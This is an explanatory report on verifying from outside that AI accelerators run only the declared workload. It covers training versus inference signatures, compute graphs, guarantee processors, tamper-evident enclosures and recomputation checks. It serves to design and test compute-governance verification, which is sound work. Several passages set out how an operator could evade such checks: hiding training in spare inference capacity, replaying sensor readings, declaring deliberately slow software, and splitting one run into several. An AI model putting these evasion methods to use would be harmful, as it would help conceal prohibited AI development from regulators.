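# Checking that AI accelerators run the workload that was declared

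## What is declared, what is checked and by whom

Workload verification means checking from outside whether AI accelerators are running what their operator claims. Accelerators are chips designed for the parallel arithmetic used in AI, and most verification experiments use NVIDIA graphics processing units (GPUs). Interest in verification comes from proposals to regulate large AI systems by national law or treaty. A rule against training certain models without approval is hard to enforce if nobody outside the company can tell what its data centre is doing.

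Suppose an operator declares that a cluster of several thousand GPUs only serves a chatbot. The verifier, who must check this without trusting the operator, wants to know whether the cluster also trains a new model. Both activities use the same chips and much of the same software, and they look the same from outside the building. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes a cruder false declaration, in which a developer with its own data centre claims to use 80% of its computing for inference (running finished models) and 20% for training, while the entire facility works on one large training run. The difference has mattered legally, because Executive Order 14110, in force in the United States from October 2023 to January 2025, required developers to report training runs of more than 10²⁶ floating-point operations (FLOP) (Rahman and Tajdari,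 2026, *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*).

The level of detail in a declaration matters because an operator can't be held to details it never declared. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026), a declaration covers only whether a GPU is reading prompts, generating replies or idle. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes far more detailed declarations, which include the model's weights, the training and usage data, the training code and, where a check needs them, intermediate results. Companies guard most of this information closely, so the verifier in that scheme would examine it only through technology that keeps it confidential.

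### Training and inference on a GPU

A GPU runs small programs called kernels, each of which does one job, such as multiplying two matrices. An ordinary processor, the host, runs the developer's software and sends the GPU a stream of kernels. Petrie and Aarne summarise the usual arrangement. A developer defines a model in a framework such as PyTorch, which turns it into a graph of operations and distributes the work over many GPUs. NVIDIA's proprietary drivers convert the kernels into machine instructions.

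The kernels work on the model's parameters, also called weights, and on intermediate results, which are all stored in high-bandwidth memory (HBM) next to the chip. Most of the traffic is between the chip and this memory, at about 3 terabytes a second on an H100, a common data-centre GPU. NVLink, the fast connection between neighbouring GPUs, carries up to 900 gigabytes a second, and PCIe, the route towards the wider network, carries up to 128. Beyond these, a backend network usually joins the racks of GPUs to one another, and a separate frontend network leads to the internet and to storage, for instance for saved copies of the weights. A verifier who taps the lines far from the chip has much less data to process but also learns less about what the chip did with it.

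Training differs from inference in that it changes the model's weights. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes training as processing initially random weights together with a dataset to modify the weights so that the model does some task better, and deployment as processing a user's input with the weights to produce an output. Training a language model takes many steps. In the forward pass of each step, the model takes in a batch of text and predicts each next token (a word or a piece of one). In the backward pass, the GPU works out how much each weight contributed to the errors. The optimiser update then adjusts the weights accordingly. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) points out that inference has no backward pass or optimiser update, and much of the work on detecting hidden training involves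 looking for traces of those two phases.

A large training run also spreads each step over many GPUs, which must exchange results before the next step can begin. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists high-bandwidth communication between accelerators among the key requirements for training state-of-the-art systems. Meta trained the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on 16,000 H100s.

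A chatbot needs only forward passes, which run in two phases. During prefill the GPU processes all the prompt's tokens at once, which keeps its arithmetic units busy. During decode it generates the reply one token at a time and fetches the weights from memory again for each token, so memory speed limits the rate and much of the chip's arithmetic capacity goes unused. This makes verification harder, because even an honest chatbot cluster has spare capacity. One of the evasions that Kimpson tests uses that capacity to run a training job as a second process beside the declared inference.

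A rule of thumb gives the approximate arithmetic needed for inference and training. In a forward pass, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token, so a model with N parameters needs about 2N FLOP per token. The backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass, a ratio that Rahman and Tajdari treat as a physical constraint on anyone who wants to hide training. This adds 4N, so training takes about 6N FLOP per token. The rule omits some work that grows with the length of the text, as well as the optimiser update, which takes comparatively little arithmetic. For the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3, the rule gives 0.8 trillion FLOP per token for inference and 2.4 trillion for training. At that size, 10²⁶ FLOP is enough to train on about 41 trillion tokens or serve about 123 trillion.

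Some models use only part of their parameters for each token, and only those count toward the compute needed. DeepSeek V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion per token, so inference takes about 74 billion FLOP per token and training about 222 billion.

### What kind, how much, and exactly what

A verifier can ask three questions about the chatbot cluster: what kind of work ran on it, how much work ran, and whether it ran exactly the computation that the operator declared. Each question needs different evidence, and an answer to one rarely settles another, though people often discuss "checking the workload" as if it were a single question.

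Checking the total amount of work can show that a declaration is incomplete, but not what was left out. Suppose the chatbot is a model of DeepSeek V3's size and the operator declares ten trillion tokens for the month, which accounts for 7.4 × 10²³ FLOP. If the verifier finds that the cluster did twice as much work, the unexplained half would have been enough to train the same model on about 3.3 trillion tokens or to serve another ten trillion tokens to undeclared customers.

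Knowing the kind of work, conversely, does not identify the model. A verifier who has established that every GPU was doing inference all month can rule out training. But the operator might still have served a second model that the rules keep off the market, and an instrument that only separates training from inference would not distinguish the two models.

Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, thought that cloud companies could probably determine the type of a workload and how much computing it used from information they largely hold already, such as billing records and basic technical data. They thought a provider would need direct access to the customer's code and data to establish finer details, such as which data went into a training run or whether the developer ran a particular safety evaluation.

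The basic way to check the exact computation is to rerun it. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) states the operator's claim as f(x) = y, where f here is the declared model with its settings, x is a prompt and y is the reply. The verifier reruns some of these claims on its own hardware and checks whether it gets y. (Alternatively, the operator can provide a zero-knowledge proof, which demonstrates the result mathematically without revealing the input.) Of the three questions, this is by far the most demanding to answer, because rerunning the computation requires the model, the input and considerable knowledge of the software.

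### Correctness and completeness

Confirming that f(x) = y for every declared computation shows that the declaration is correct, but not that it is complete. A complete declaration covers everything the cluster computed. Suppose the verifier reruns every chat from a month and every reply matches. The declared operations took place as declared, but the operator may also have trained a model at night without declaring it.

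A run can also be complete but not correct. Suppose the operator declares that a second model screens each reply for dangerous content before the user receives it, but secretly skips the screening to save money. The run is complete because the declaration covers everything that ran, but it is not correct because a declared operation never took place. If the operator instead swaps the declared model for a smaller one, the run is neither complete nor correct.

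Correctness and completeness need different evidence. A verifier can check correctness by rerunning a sample of the declared work. But rerunning declared chats, however many, can't reveal undeclared work that the chips did at night. To check completeness, the verifier has to estimate everything the chips did or could have done and subtract the declared work. Any error in that total leaves room to hide undeclared work, which is why Baker and colleagues doubt that power meters and similar sensors could robustly catch small-scale deployments.

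The subtraction also assumes that the declared computation really ran. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), a study of how tightly a power meter can bound undeclared work, states this assumption explicitly. Nobody can confirm it from the power meter alone. If an operator declares ten trillion tokens but serves only five, the electricity for the other five is available for something else, and the total still matches the declaration. This kind of completeness check therefore depends on a separate correctness check. Rounding errors create a smaller gap, because GPUs can round the same calculation slightly differently under different software and hardware conditions. According to *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, a verifier who has to tolerate small mismatches may also be tolerating software modified to hide additional computation.

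### Who might be cheating

What counts as good evidence depends on what the party being checked controls. Rahman and Tajdari consider two adversaries that appear, under various names, in most of this literature. One is a cloud tenant, who rents GPU time and wants to disguise training from the cloud company. The tenant chooses its own programs but doesn't control the hardware or the operating system, the software that divides the machine among customers. The cloud company can therefore be reasonably sure that the readings it gets from a GPU's built-in sensors are real.

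The other adversary owns or operates the machine and hides training from an outside regulator. An owner controls all the software, including whatever reports the sensor values. Gargiulo and Kulp warn that the owner could send numbers no sensor measured, or replay the readings of an authorised job while running a different one, and that no improvement in analysing the readings would help. Rahman and Tajdari therefore claim their results for this adversary only on the condition, a large one, that protected hardware stops the owner from tampering with the counters or feeding invented values to the monitor.

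The alternative is to put the instrument out of the owner's reach. In Kimpson's set-up, the verifier owns a current probe on the GPU's power supply, and the operator controls the software but cannot touch the probe. The verifier can then trust the reading, but the operator can still influence the power draw being measured. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* lists what such an operator can vary freely: the workload, the values used in the arithmetic, the number formats, the clock speeds and the machine's idle states.

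Owners also differ in resources. A company that secretly breaks domestic rules has to involve few employees, because any of them may report it. Petrie and Aarne compare the Volkswagen emissions affair, which involved dozens of employees. A state could assign hundreds of specialists to the task. It might also have helped design the verification equipment, which would have let it build in subtle weaknesses. A method that is adequate against a company or a cloud tenant could be of very little use against a state, so a detection rate is hard to interpret unless the adversary is named.

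Most schemes use a hash commitment to detect whether an owner has later rewritten its records. A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint of a piece of data. Nobody can feasibly recover the data from the hash or construct different data with the same hash. If the owner hands over the hash today, the verifier learns nothing about the contents, but it can detect any alteration when it asks for the data next month.

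*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes hashing everything that enters or leaves a data centre serving a chatbot or similar model, so that an auditor can later demand the original data behind any hash. Petrie and Aarne discuss hashing a chip's memory at random moments, an idea from Yonadav Shavit's 2023 proposal for checking training runs. A hash commits the operator to a record, but that record may be false. It therefore matters a great deal who computes the hash and whether the real data pass through the device that computes it.

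### Declared and undeclared uses

Baker and colleagues turn the split between correct and complete declarations into a plan for a whole verification regime. Their concern is large-scale computing, by which they mean thousands of high-end AI chips working for several months, and they divide the task into four subgoals:

- **1.A** The operator really carried out the declared training or inference.
- **1.B** The declared work, taken as accurate, complies with the rules.
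- **2.A** Nobody made large undeclared use of the declared clusters.
- **2.B** There are no large undeclared clusters.

In the chatbot case, 1.A is the question of whether the replies came from the declared model, and 1.B is whether that model had, for example, the safety tests that the rules require. Training at night falls under 2.A, and a second data centre that the operator never mentioned falls under 2.B.

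The division into subgoals is useful mainly because an operator who wants to hide one violation will pick the subgoal where detection is least likely. The regime as a whole is therefore about as good as its weakest part, although several small violations spread over different subgoals could still add up, according to the same paper. An operator has no need to forge chat replies if the verifier never accounts for idle GPU time, or to disguise training on a monitored cluster if an unmonitored one is available. Instruments attached to known GPUs cannot detect hidden clusters. Cankaya and colleagues, who aim at 1.A and 2.A, place such clusters outside their scope, and finding them is work for inspectors, intelligence services and whistleblowers.

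Subgoal 1.B is to check whether the declared work is permissible. This is a question about the declaration, so if the declaration is detailed enough, the verifier can answer it before the run begins. The other subgoals are to check whether the declared work took place and whether anything else did, which the verifier can do only once the run has begun.

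## Vetting a declared compute graph before it runs

A compute graph records a workload's operations and the data that flow between them. Petrie and Aarne call it a static declaration when the operator hands over the whole graph before the work starts. (In a dynamic declaration, the operator declares each operation as the chip performs it.) This is part of their proposal for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG, which would seal each AI chip in an enclosure with a small, auditable "guarantee processor" that checks the chip's work. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes flexHEG as still in early design, so most of the evidence on whether software can vet such graphs comes from tools built for other purposes.

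### What the operator hands over

The declaration lists atomic operations on chunks of data. An operation is either arithmetic, such as multiplying two matrices, or a data transfer, perhaps to another machine. Each entry also gives the type of the input and output tensors (the arrays of numbers that GPUs work on), meaning their dimensions and number format, such as 16-bit floating point. Put in order, the entries show how every chunk of data was produced.

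The operator does not have to explain how the chip performs an operation, so two kernels that multiply the same matrices by different methods count as the same entry. This keeps the description language simpler than a programming language, and presumably lets developers keep their hand-tuned kernels private. The language can also have a small vocabulary, because AI chips are specialised. Google's chips, for example, mainly support tensor operations, ordinary arithmetic and a few functions such as exponentials. Petrie and Aarne consider both a fixed library of checkable operations and letting developers define their own in general-purpose code, which would need more care over security.

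PyTorch and NVIDIA's CUDA software already support static graphs, so developers would have a starting point. Petrie and Aarne still estimate about 20 person-years of work for the language and the system that checks it, plus four for tools that translate existing kernels.

### What a checker can work out from the graph

An operator might declare that eight GPUs will fine-tune a dense model with 7 billion parameters in a thousand identical steps of a million tokens each. Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further on a smaller dataset.

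The amount of arithmetic is the easiest thing to derive. Multiplying an m × k matrix by a k × n matrix takes about 2mkn FLOP, so passing 8,192 tokens, each represented by 4,096 numbers, through a 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix takes about 275 billion FLOP. The checker does this calculation for every operation and adds up the results. The total should be close to the rule of thumb of 6 FLOP per parameter per token, but it is more exact because the graph includes operations that the rule leaves out. The graph also includes work that is repeated deliberately. Developers often discard intermediate results to save memory and recompute them in the backward pass, so the hardware does more operations than the algorithm requires.

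The checker can calculate peak memory use from the tensor sizes and the order of operations. Each tensor takes up memory from the operation that creates it until the last operation that reads it, and the peak is the highest total at any moment. In 16-bit format, the model's weights need 14 GB. In a common training set-up, the gradients (which the optimiser uses to update the weights) need another 14 GB, and the optimiser keeps three 32-bit numbers per parameter, which adds 84 GB. The total is 112 GB, or 14 GB per GPU, before counting intermediate results. An operator who declared plain inference with the same weights would need another explanation for the remaining 98 GB, such as a large store of ongoing chats.

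Only training changes the weights, so the checker can look for training by following the weights through the graph. In training, for each multiplication of an input X by weights W in the forward pass, the backward pass contains two more of the same size, so it takes twice as much computation. One multiplication combines the error signal with W to pass the error back to the previous layer, and the other combines the error signal with X to produce a gradient of the same shape as W. A later operation uses the gradient to compute new weights, which the next step reads. Some ordinary fine-tuning methods leave the original weights unchanged and train small added matrices instead, so the checker has to follow any data that change in one step and affect the next.

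Transfers show which devices work together. If eight GPUs train a model on separate shares of each batch, they must combine their gradients at every step, and a full set of gradients is 14 GB. Eight GPUs that serve the same model need not exchange anything, because the weights fit on one GPU. The difference is less clear for larger models, because GPUs that split a model between them also exchange data during inference.

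Petrie and Aarne expect the number of linked accelerators and the FLOP used to produce a given output to be relatively easy to determine once the graph exists. They estimate that basic checks would take four person-years and that exploring more sophisticated ones would take at least ten. They count detecting gradient descent, the standard method of training, among the higher-level checks. Its usual pattern is regular, but an operator could hide it by writing the mathematics in a different form.

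The FLOP count also covers only what is in the graph. The graph for a fine-tuning job leaves out the training that produced the starting weights. If that training used 2 trillion tokens, it took 8.4 × 10²² FLOP, two thousand times as much as the declared job. Petrie and Aarne warn that a developer could exploit this by presenting one large training run as several unrelated runs in sequence. To enforce a cap on the total computing used to produce a model, the verifier must therefore link graphs from different jobs, including jobs on other clusters.

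Spreading a model over thousands of GPUs also adds splits, transfers and rearrangements of tensors, which make the graph much harder to follow. A verifier might prefer to study the short, single-device version of the model and let software confirm that the distributed version computes the same thing. *Verifying Computational Graphs in Production-Grade Distributed Machine Learning Frameworks* (Zulkifli, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) presents Scalify, a tool that makes this comparison. Scalify loads both graphs into one structure and applies rewriting rules that group expressions with the same meaning. If the two final outputs are in the same group, the graphs are equivalent. Because most layers of a language model have the same structure, the tool can reuse its result for one layer on the next.

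Scalify checked graphs of the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 within minutes on an ordinary machine. It caught and located 17 of 19 known bugs and found five new ones in Amazon's software. According to Zulkifli and colleagues, an earlier tool called TrainVerify, which turns the graphs into logical formulas, can take days on very large models. Scalify may fail to verify some correct graphs, but it should not pass an incorrect one as long as its rules are sound. *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (2026) points out that comparing models written in different frameworks is harder, because the frameworks use different sets of operations and some kernels are opaque. All these tools help honest developers find mistakes. For instance, Scalify lets users add their own rewriting rules, which a verifier could hardly allow an operator to do.

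### How much a time budget can hide

For the fine-tuning job, the rule of thumb gives 6 × 7 × 10⁹ × 10⁹ = 4.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Suppose each GPU has a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, roughly that of an H100 in 16-bit arithmetic. Real workloads run well below the peak because the arithmetic units spend time waiting for memory and for other GPUs. If the operator declares 40% utilisation, the eight GPUs together do 3.2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and need 13,125 seconds, or about 3.6 hours.

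The verifier approves the job and later confirms that the GPUs were busy for 3.6 hours. But if they actually reached 50% utilisation, they could have performed 5.25 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in that time, about 10¹⁹ more than the operator declared. The table shows how the gap grows.

| Utilisation really reached | FLOP possible in 3.6 hours | Room for undeclared FLOP | Extra training tokens for the same model |
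|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 4.2 × 10¹⁹ | none | none |
| 45% | 4.7 × 10¹⁹ | 0.5 × 10¹⁹ | 125 million |
| 50% | 5.3 × 10¹⁹ | 1.1 × 10¹⁹ | 250 million |
| 60% | 6.3 × 10¹⁹ | 2.1 × 10¹⁹ | 500 million |
| 100% | 10.5 × 10¹⁹ | 6.3 × 10¹⁹ | 1.5 billion |

The last row can't be reached in practice, but it is the only limit a verifier can be sure of from the published peak speed alone. If the verifier assumes the chips run at 40% of peak when they can reach 50%, there is room at any scale for undeclared work equal to a quarter of the declared work. A declared run of 10²⁶ FLOP could therefore conceal another 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

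A more detailed graph does not close this gap, because it fixes the number of declared operations, while the uncertainty is about how fast the hardware could have done them. The verifier could time the declared graph on identical GPUs of its own, which would expose an operator who lied about the speed. But an operator who plans to cheat could declare inefficient software, and the timing would then confirm the slow speed. The verifier needs to know how fast a skilled team could make the same job run, which is much harder to establish.

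The number format adds to the uncertainty. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* gives the published peak of an A100, an older data-centre GPU, as 312 trillion operations per second in 16-bit floating point and 624 trillion with 8-bit integers. If declared 16-bit work leaves an hour free, hidden work that can use 8-bit integers could therefore perform up to twice as many operations in that hour as the declared work could. Honest operators also need some slack. Meta's training run for Llama 3 had 466 interruptions in 54 days, according to Petrie and Aarne, so a verifier who treated every delay as suspicious would raise frequent false alarms.

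The same uncertainty weakens compute accounting, which Scher and Thiergart (2024) describe in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. A data centre registers what its chips do, lets others check the register, and then argues that too few chip-hours remain for a violation. Scher and Thiergart concede that this argument is non-trivial for most ways of classifying work. In the fine-tuning example, the register would account for every chip-hour and still leave room for 10¹⁹ undeclared FLOP.

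### Routing, Rice's theorem and purpose

A static graph has to be complete before the run, so it cannot include any step that depends on data that do not exist yet. Mixture-of-experts models such as DeepSeek V3 are the standard example of a workload with such steps. Each layer contains many alternative blocks, called experts, and a small router sends each token to a few of them. The choice of experts, and therefore of GPUs, depends on the token itself. Petrie and Aarne conclude that a standard static graph cannot describe this kind of routing.

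If the router always picks the same number of equally large experts, the checker can still calculate the FLOP per token, but it can't predict the transfers. A developer could restore a static graph by reserving a fixed number of places per expert in every batch, but this would leave some places empty and some tokens without a place at their chosen expert.

Chatbots have a similar problem even when the model is dense. The model stops writing when it produces an end marker, so nobody knows in advance how many decode steps a reply will take. Petrie and Aarne's example of a suitable workload is a dense network that performs a fixed number of inference steps. The operator of a chatbot cluster could declare the graph of one step and a maximum number of steps, but the verifier would then be approving a range of workloads rather than one.

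Rice's theorem, a 1953 result in the theory of computation, looks like a more fundamental obstacle. It implies that no algorithm can decide, for every possible program, whether the program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. This follows from the halting problem, which no algorithm can solve in general, of deciding whether a program will ever finish. A perfect detector for programs that train a model, for example, would solve it. For any program P that trains nothing, one can write a new program that runs P and then trains a model. The new program trains a model only if P finishes, so the detector would also reveal whether P finishes.

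Petrie and Aarne say it is unclear how relevant such limits are to accelerator workloads. The theorem is about programs that can loop indefinitely, while a static graph is a finite list of operations that a checker can go through in full. But the difficulty could return if developers are allowed to define operations in general-purpose code, or if the declaration contains loops whose length depends on the data.

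Real accelerator code may also be much easier to analyze than programs in general. An, Wang and Qian (2026), in *AccelSync*, studied kernels for Chinese AI chips that pass data through a fixed number of stages in a fixed pattern. They proved that, for these kernels, an algorithm can always determine whether one unit of the chip might read data before another unit's result is available, in time that grows at most with the square of the number of memory events. Their tool checked 6,292 production kernels from Huawei's library in under 48 seconds. But this property is narrow, and the proof does not cover kernels whose pattern depends on the data.

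A verifier can also get around Rice's theorem by rejecting any program it cannot prove harmless, because the theorem only rules out a checker that answers correctly for every program. Honest developers with unusual code may then have harmless programs rejected. For declared graphs, data-dependent routing therefore looks like a more serious practical problem than the theorem.

Even a perfect analysis of the operations would not reveal their purpose. The graph of the 7-billion-parameter job is the same whether the model learns from customer-service transcripts or from instructions for making a nerve agent, because it specifies only the size of the tensor that holds the text. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores for its own outputs, computes gradients and updates weights as other training does, and Petrie and Aarne leave its detection to their later, more ambitious checks.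 A cluster can also run declared inference for a month, save the replies, and supply them as training data for a later model while every graph remains accurate. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that the boundary between training and inference may become unreliable for governance as fine-tuning grows more powerful and models do more of their work at inference time.

Checking a job against rules about data or intent requires something besides its compute graph, such as a training specification that fixes the data in advance, or people who can look at the job in context.

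### Restricting the software or reading the code

A verifier could limit what developers can write instead of analysing whatever they write. In framework-based verification, another of Petrie and Aarne's options, developers can reach the hardware only through an approved framework with a limited set of functions. If the framework has no function for a forbidden kind of work, the verifier doesn't need to detect that work. The framework could accept only static graphs, which would rule out data-dependent loops, or require developers to declare the architecture up front, which would make the model's size and number of layers trivial to check.

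However, a framework that offers general matrix multiplication also offers most of what training needs, because the backward pass, like the forward pass, consists largely of matrix multiplications. A framework meant only for inference would have to offer something much coarser, such as a function that loads an approved model and returns its replies. That might suit a company that serves finished models, but it would be useless to a research group that tries out new architectures. Petrie and Aarne acknowledge that developers would have to change their workflows. They also suggest adapting an existing tool such as PyTorch, though code that was never intended to be secure may contain vulnerabilities. The approach also fails if the operator can reach the chip without going through the framework.

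Human inspectors, by contrast, can read the training code, look at the data and ask an engineer why a job exists, so they have some chance of judging its purpose. They can also handle mixture-of-experts routing and architectures that no library of operations covers. Scher and Thiergart stress that greater access, such as physical inspection, can often substitute for technical mechanisms that do not exist yet. They think even temporary access to code would help, because it would supply correctly labelled examples for instruments that classify workloads from outside.

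The drawbacks are secrecy and labour. A leading AI developer's code is among its most valuable secrets, and it would be especially reluctant to show it to a rival state's inspectors. Petrie and Aarne expect manual audits to take skilled engineers a lot of time because a workload may hide a violation in subtle ways, especially if developers use very different architectures. They discuss auditing mainly for logs of completed work, and suggest easing the secrecy problem by releasing logs after a delay or only after an incident. Neither compromise works for approval in advance. They also propose a language model that reviews material on the developer's own premises and has no way to send out what it reads. This might work better, although they propose it for logs of kernels and usage rather than for source code.

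A restricted framework seems the most robust choice for a routine inference service, since it leaves little to interpret. Inspectors are hardest to replace for novel research. Graph analysis suits the many conventional training runs that fall between these two cases, where the structure is regular and the developer wants to keep the details private. All three methods are of little use if the operator can run something other than what the verifier approved.

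### A precedent in GPU security

*Honeycomb* (Mai, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) is a working security system that analyses GPU programs before they run and blocks any it has not analysed. It was designed to let several applications share a GPU without trusting one another. When an application loads a kernel, Honeycomb's validator reads the machine code and accepts the kernel only if it can prove that the kernel never reads leftover values from the chip's registers, that every memory access stays within the permitted region, and that execution can't jump to unexpected places in the code.

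The memory proof expresses each address as a formula. Mai and colleagues give the example of a kernel that fills a stretch of memory with a value. It runs in up to 128 blocks of 256 threads, and each thread writes one 4-byte number, so the last thread's write begins at most 131,068 bytes after the starting address. If the permitted region extends far enough to contain that write, the kernel is safe in every possible execution. The kernel comes with preconditions that specify the numbers of blocks and threads and the range of starting addresses. At each launch, a trusted monitor checks the actual values against these preconditions and blocks any kernel that has not passed validation.

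Data-dependent behaviour is also a problem here. When a kernel looks up an address in memory and then writes to it, the validator cannot know the address in advance, so the developer has to insert a check that runs with the kernel. Such cases were rare in AI workloads. Inference with BERT, a language model, and ResNet18, an image classifier, needed no inserted checks. Training a small GPT-type model needed 44, for sorting routines that took less than 0.02% of the running time.

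Validating the 73 kernels of the GPT training job took 162 milliseconds in total and happened only once, when the application loaded. With all the protections switched on, BERT ran 2% slower and the GPT training ran no slower. Across all 23 applications, the results ranged from 11% faster to 27% slower. Some ran faster because Honeycomb uses a simpler driver. Preparing the GPT job took more effort because it needed 1,529 preconditions. Mai and colleagues wrote a script to generate them, and found that making PyTorch use the validated kernels was harder.

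Honeycomb proves where a kernel may read and write, not what it computes, so it solves a different problem from the verifier's. A kernel that helps to train a prohibited model passes as long as it stays within its own memory. The validator also examines kernels one at a time, whereas a training run is a pattern across thousands of kernel launches on many GPUs. Mai and colleagues tested Honeycomb on a single consumer graphics card, an AMD RX 6900 XT.

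Honeycomb's design still offers two lessons for vetting declarations. The first is to keep the validator simple, because everyone has to trust it. Mai and colleagues left out a general theorem prover, which can run to half a million lines of code, and instead made developers rewrite the occasional awkward kernel. The second is to tie the approved code to the code that runs, which Honeycomb does with a monitor at launch. It can enforce this because a kernel is a fixed piece of machine code that the monitor itself loads onto the GPU. A declared compute graph is only a description that the operator's software still has to turn into kernels, so the verifier must find another way to establish that the chip performed the declared operations.

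## Checking declared operations while the accelerator runs them

While a workload runs on a flexHEG chip, the guarantee processor monitors what enters and leaves the accelerator, compares it with what the operator declares, and signs a statement of the result. The verifier needs only this statement, so the developer's code and data can stay on the device. In the version that Petrie and Aarne favour, the verifier has to trust the guarantee processor, the secure enclosure and the interlock, each for a different reason.

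### The guarantee processor, the enclosure and the interlock

The guarantee processor is a general-purpose processor with its own clock, a source of random numbers and a private key for signing its findings. The verifier has to trust that it runs only the published code, which is hard if a rival state helped to design or manufacture it. Petrie and Aarne suggest publishing the whole design and comparing it with scans of randomly selected chips. They also suggest fitting processors from three manufacturers and following the majority when their results differ, although this gives a saboteur more suppliers to infiltrate.

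The secure enclosure is a sealed case around the accelerator, its memory and the guarantee processor. Without it, the owner could rewire the board or extract the signing key and forge statements. A tamper-evident enclosure shows an inspector that somebody has opened it. A tamper-responsive one detects the breach, for example through a conductive mesh in its walls, and erases the keys or destroys the chip. Petrie and Aarne think tamper evidence is enough for verification, as long as nobody could tamper with a large number of devices unnoticed. If the hardware must enforce a rule in future, the enclosure needs to be tamper-responsive, because a broken seal won't deter an owner who has decided to break the rule openly.

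Enclosures have practical problems too. A single NVIDIA B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, so its enclosure must let air or coolant through. A case that holds many accelerators is easier to design than one for each chip, but it is more likely to contain a failed part that nobody can replace without opening it. Small tamper-responsive enclosures for cryptographic hardware have existed for decades, but Petrie and Aarne expect that a state could probably defeat the best ones available, at a cost per device that is hard to estimate.

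The interlock is a component that all data to and from the accelerator must pass through. It lets the guarantee processor observe the traffic directly, so the accelerator's internal workings can remain a black box. The verifier has to trust that the data has no other route and that the interlock reports the traffic accurately. The interlock can also encrypt outgoing data so that only approved chips can read it. This reveals which accelerators are working together.

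An interlock close to the chip can monitor more of the chip's activity, but it has to keep up with more data. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all the traffic between an H100 and its memory would take computing power equal to about 11% of the chip's own. The figure is about 3% for NVLink traffic and about 0.5% for PCIe traffic.

Petrie and Aarne would prefer to start with the network interface controller, the card that connects a server to the wider network. Data-centre owners can already swap this card for another manufacturer's, and Amazon builds its own. But traffic between the chip and its memory doesn't pass through the card, and in an ordinary server neither do the kernels that the host sends to the GPU. To check the computation, the card would therefore have to read the GPU's memory over PCIe. Petrie and Aarne warn that a sophisticated operator might be able to fake those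 readings, and that NVIDIA's confidential-computing mode, as of 2025, blocked outside devices from reading that memory at all.

### Declaring each operation as it happens

With dynamic declaration, the host or the accelerator declares each operation as it happens, including the blocks of memory it reads and writes. The guarantee processor checks each declaration and adds it to a log. Periodically, perhaps whenever the developer saves a copy of the weights, the processor checks whether the compute graph recorded so far complies with the rules.

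Declaring operations at run time makes it possible to check mixture-of-experts models, which are hard to describe in a static graph. The router has already chosen its experts when the operation is declared, so the log records where the data went. Chatbot replies can also be any length, because the log records operations as they happen. Rice's theorem matters little here, because the guarantee processor doesn't have to predict what a program might do.

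The drawback is that nobody can approve the work in advance. This hardly matters if a rule caps a training run at 10²⁶ FLOP, because the guarantee processor can track the total and stop the accelerator at the limit. But if a rule forbids all training on a cluster, the log can reveal a violation only after some training has taken place. Frequent checks would probably still be enough for most rules about large models, because a few steps of training achieve very little.

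Timing looks like a harder problem. The host queues kernels ahead of time, several may run at once, and the GPU soon overwrites intermediate results. If a guarantee processor reads a block of memory too late, it will read different data. If it makes the accelerator wait, it slows down correctly declared work. Petrie and Aarne recommend starting by measuring when kernels run and memory changes on real accelerators, and they count this timing among the main uncertainties about the scheme's feasibility.

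### Reading kernels or recomputing results

A declaration made during the run can still be false, so the guarantee processor has to confirm it. One way is to read the kernels that the accelerator receives. If the operator declares a matrix multiplication and the matching kernel arrives, the guarantee processor accepts that the multiplication took place. This takes little computing, but it works only if the guarantee processor sees every instruction and the accelerator executes each one faithfully. If a state designs its own accelerators, a rival might not trust them to do that.

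The other way is to recompute a random portion of the results, which requires no trust in the accelerator. In the 275-billion-FLOP multiplication from the previous section, 8,192 tokens pass through a 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix. Recomputing one entry of the product takes only about 8,200 FLOP, and the guarantee processor needs just one row of the input and one column of the weights, or 16 KB in 16-bit format.

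Checking a single entry of a matrix product can easily miss an error if the operator has falsified only part of the product. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026), which proposes test computations to measure how busy a GPU is, mentions a way to check a whole matrix with little computation, using random linear combinations of its rows and columns. Suppose the accelerator returns C as the product of A and B. The checker picks a random vector r, multiplies B by r and then A by the result, and compares the answer with C × r. If C is wrong, the two results will probably differ, and repeating the test with new vectors makes an error less likely to go undetected.

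For the example above, one such test takes about 170 million FLOP, or 0.06% of the original work. But the checker has to read all three matrices, which total about 168 MB. Reading them over PCIe at 128 GB/s takes 1.3 milliseconds, while an H100 near its peak speed finishes the multiplication in about 0.3 milliseconds. A checker outside the chip could therefore test only some of the operations this way, because it would be limited by memory access rather than arithmetic.

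Rounding complicates both kinds of recomputation, because a guarantee processor is not a GPU and may round differently. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* reports that inference on NVIDIA hardware can be reproduced to the last bit if the operator records details such as the GPU model and the software avoids atomic floating-point additions, in which several threads add to the same number in no fixed order. With sparse sampling, a checker could imitate the GPU's arithmetic in software, even though this is slow. The random-vector test would still need some tolerance for rounding, because it adds numbers in a different order from the original multiplication.

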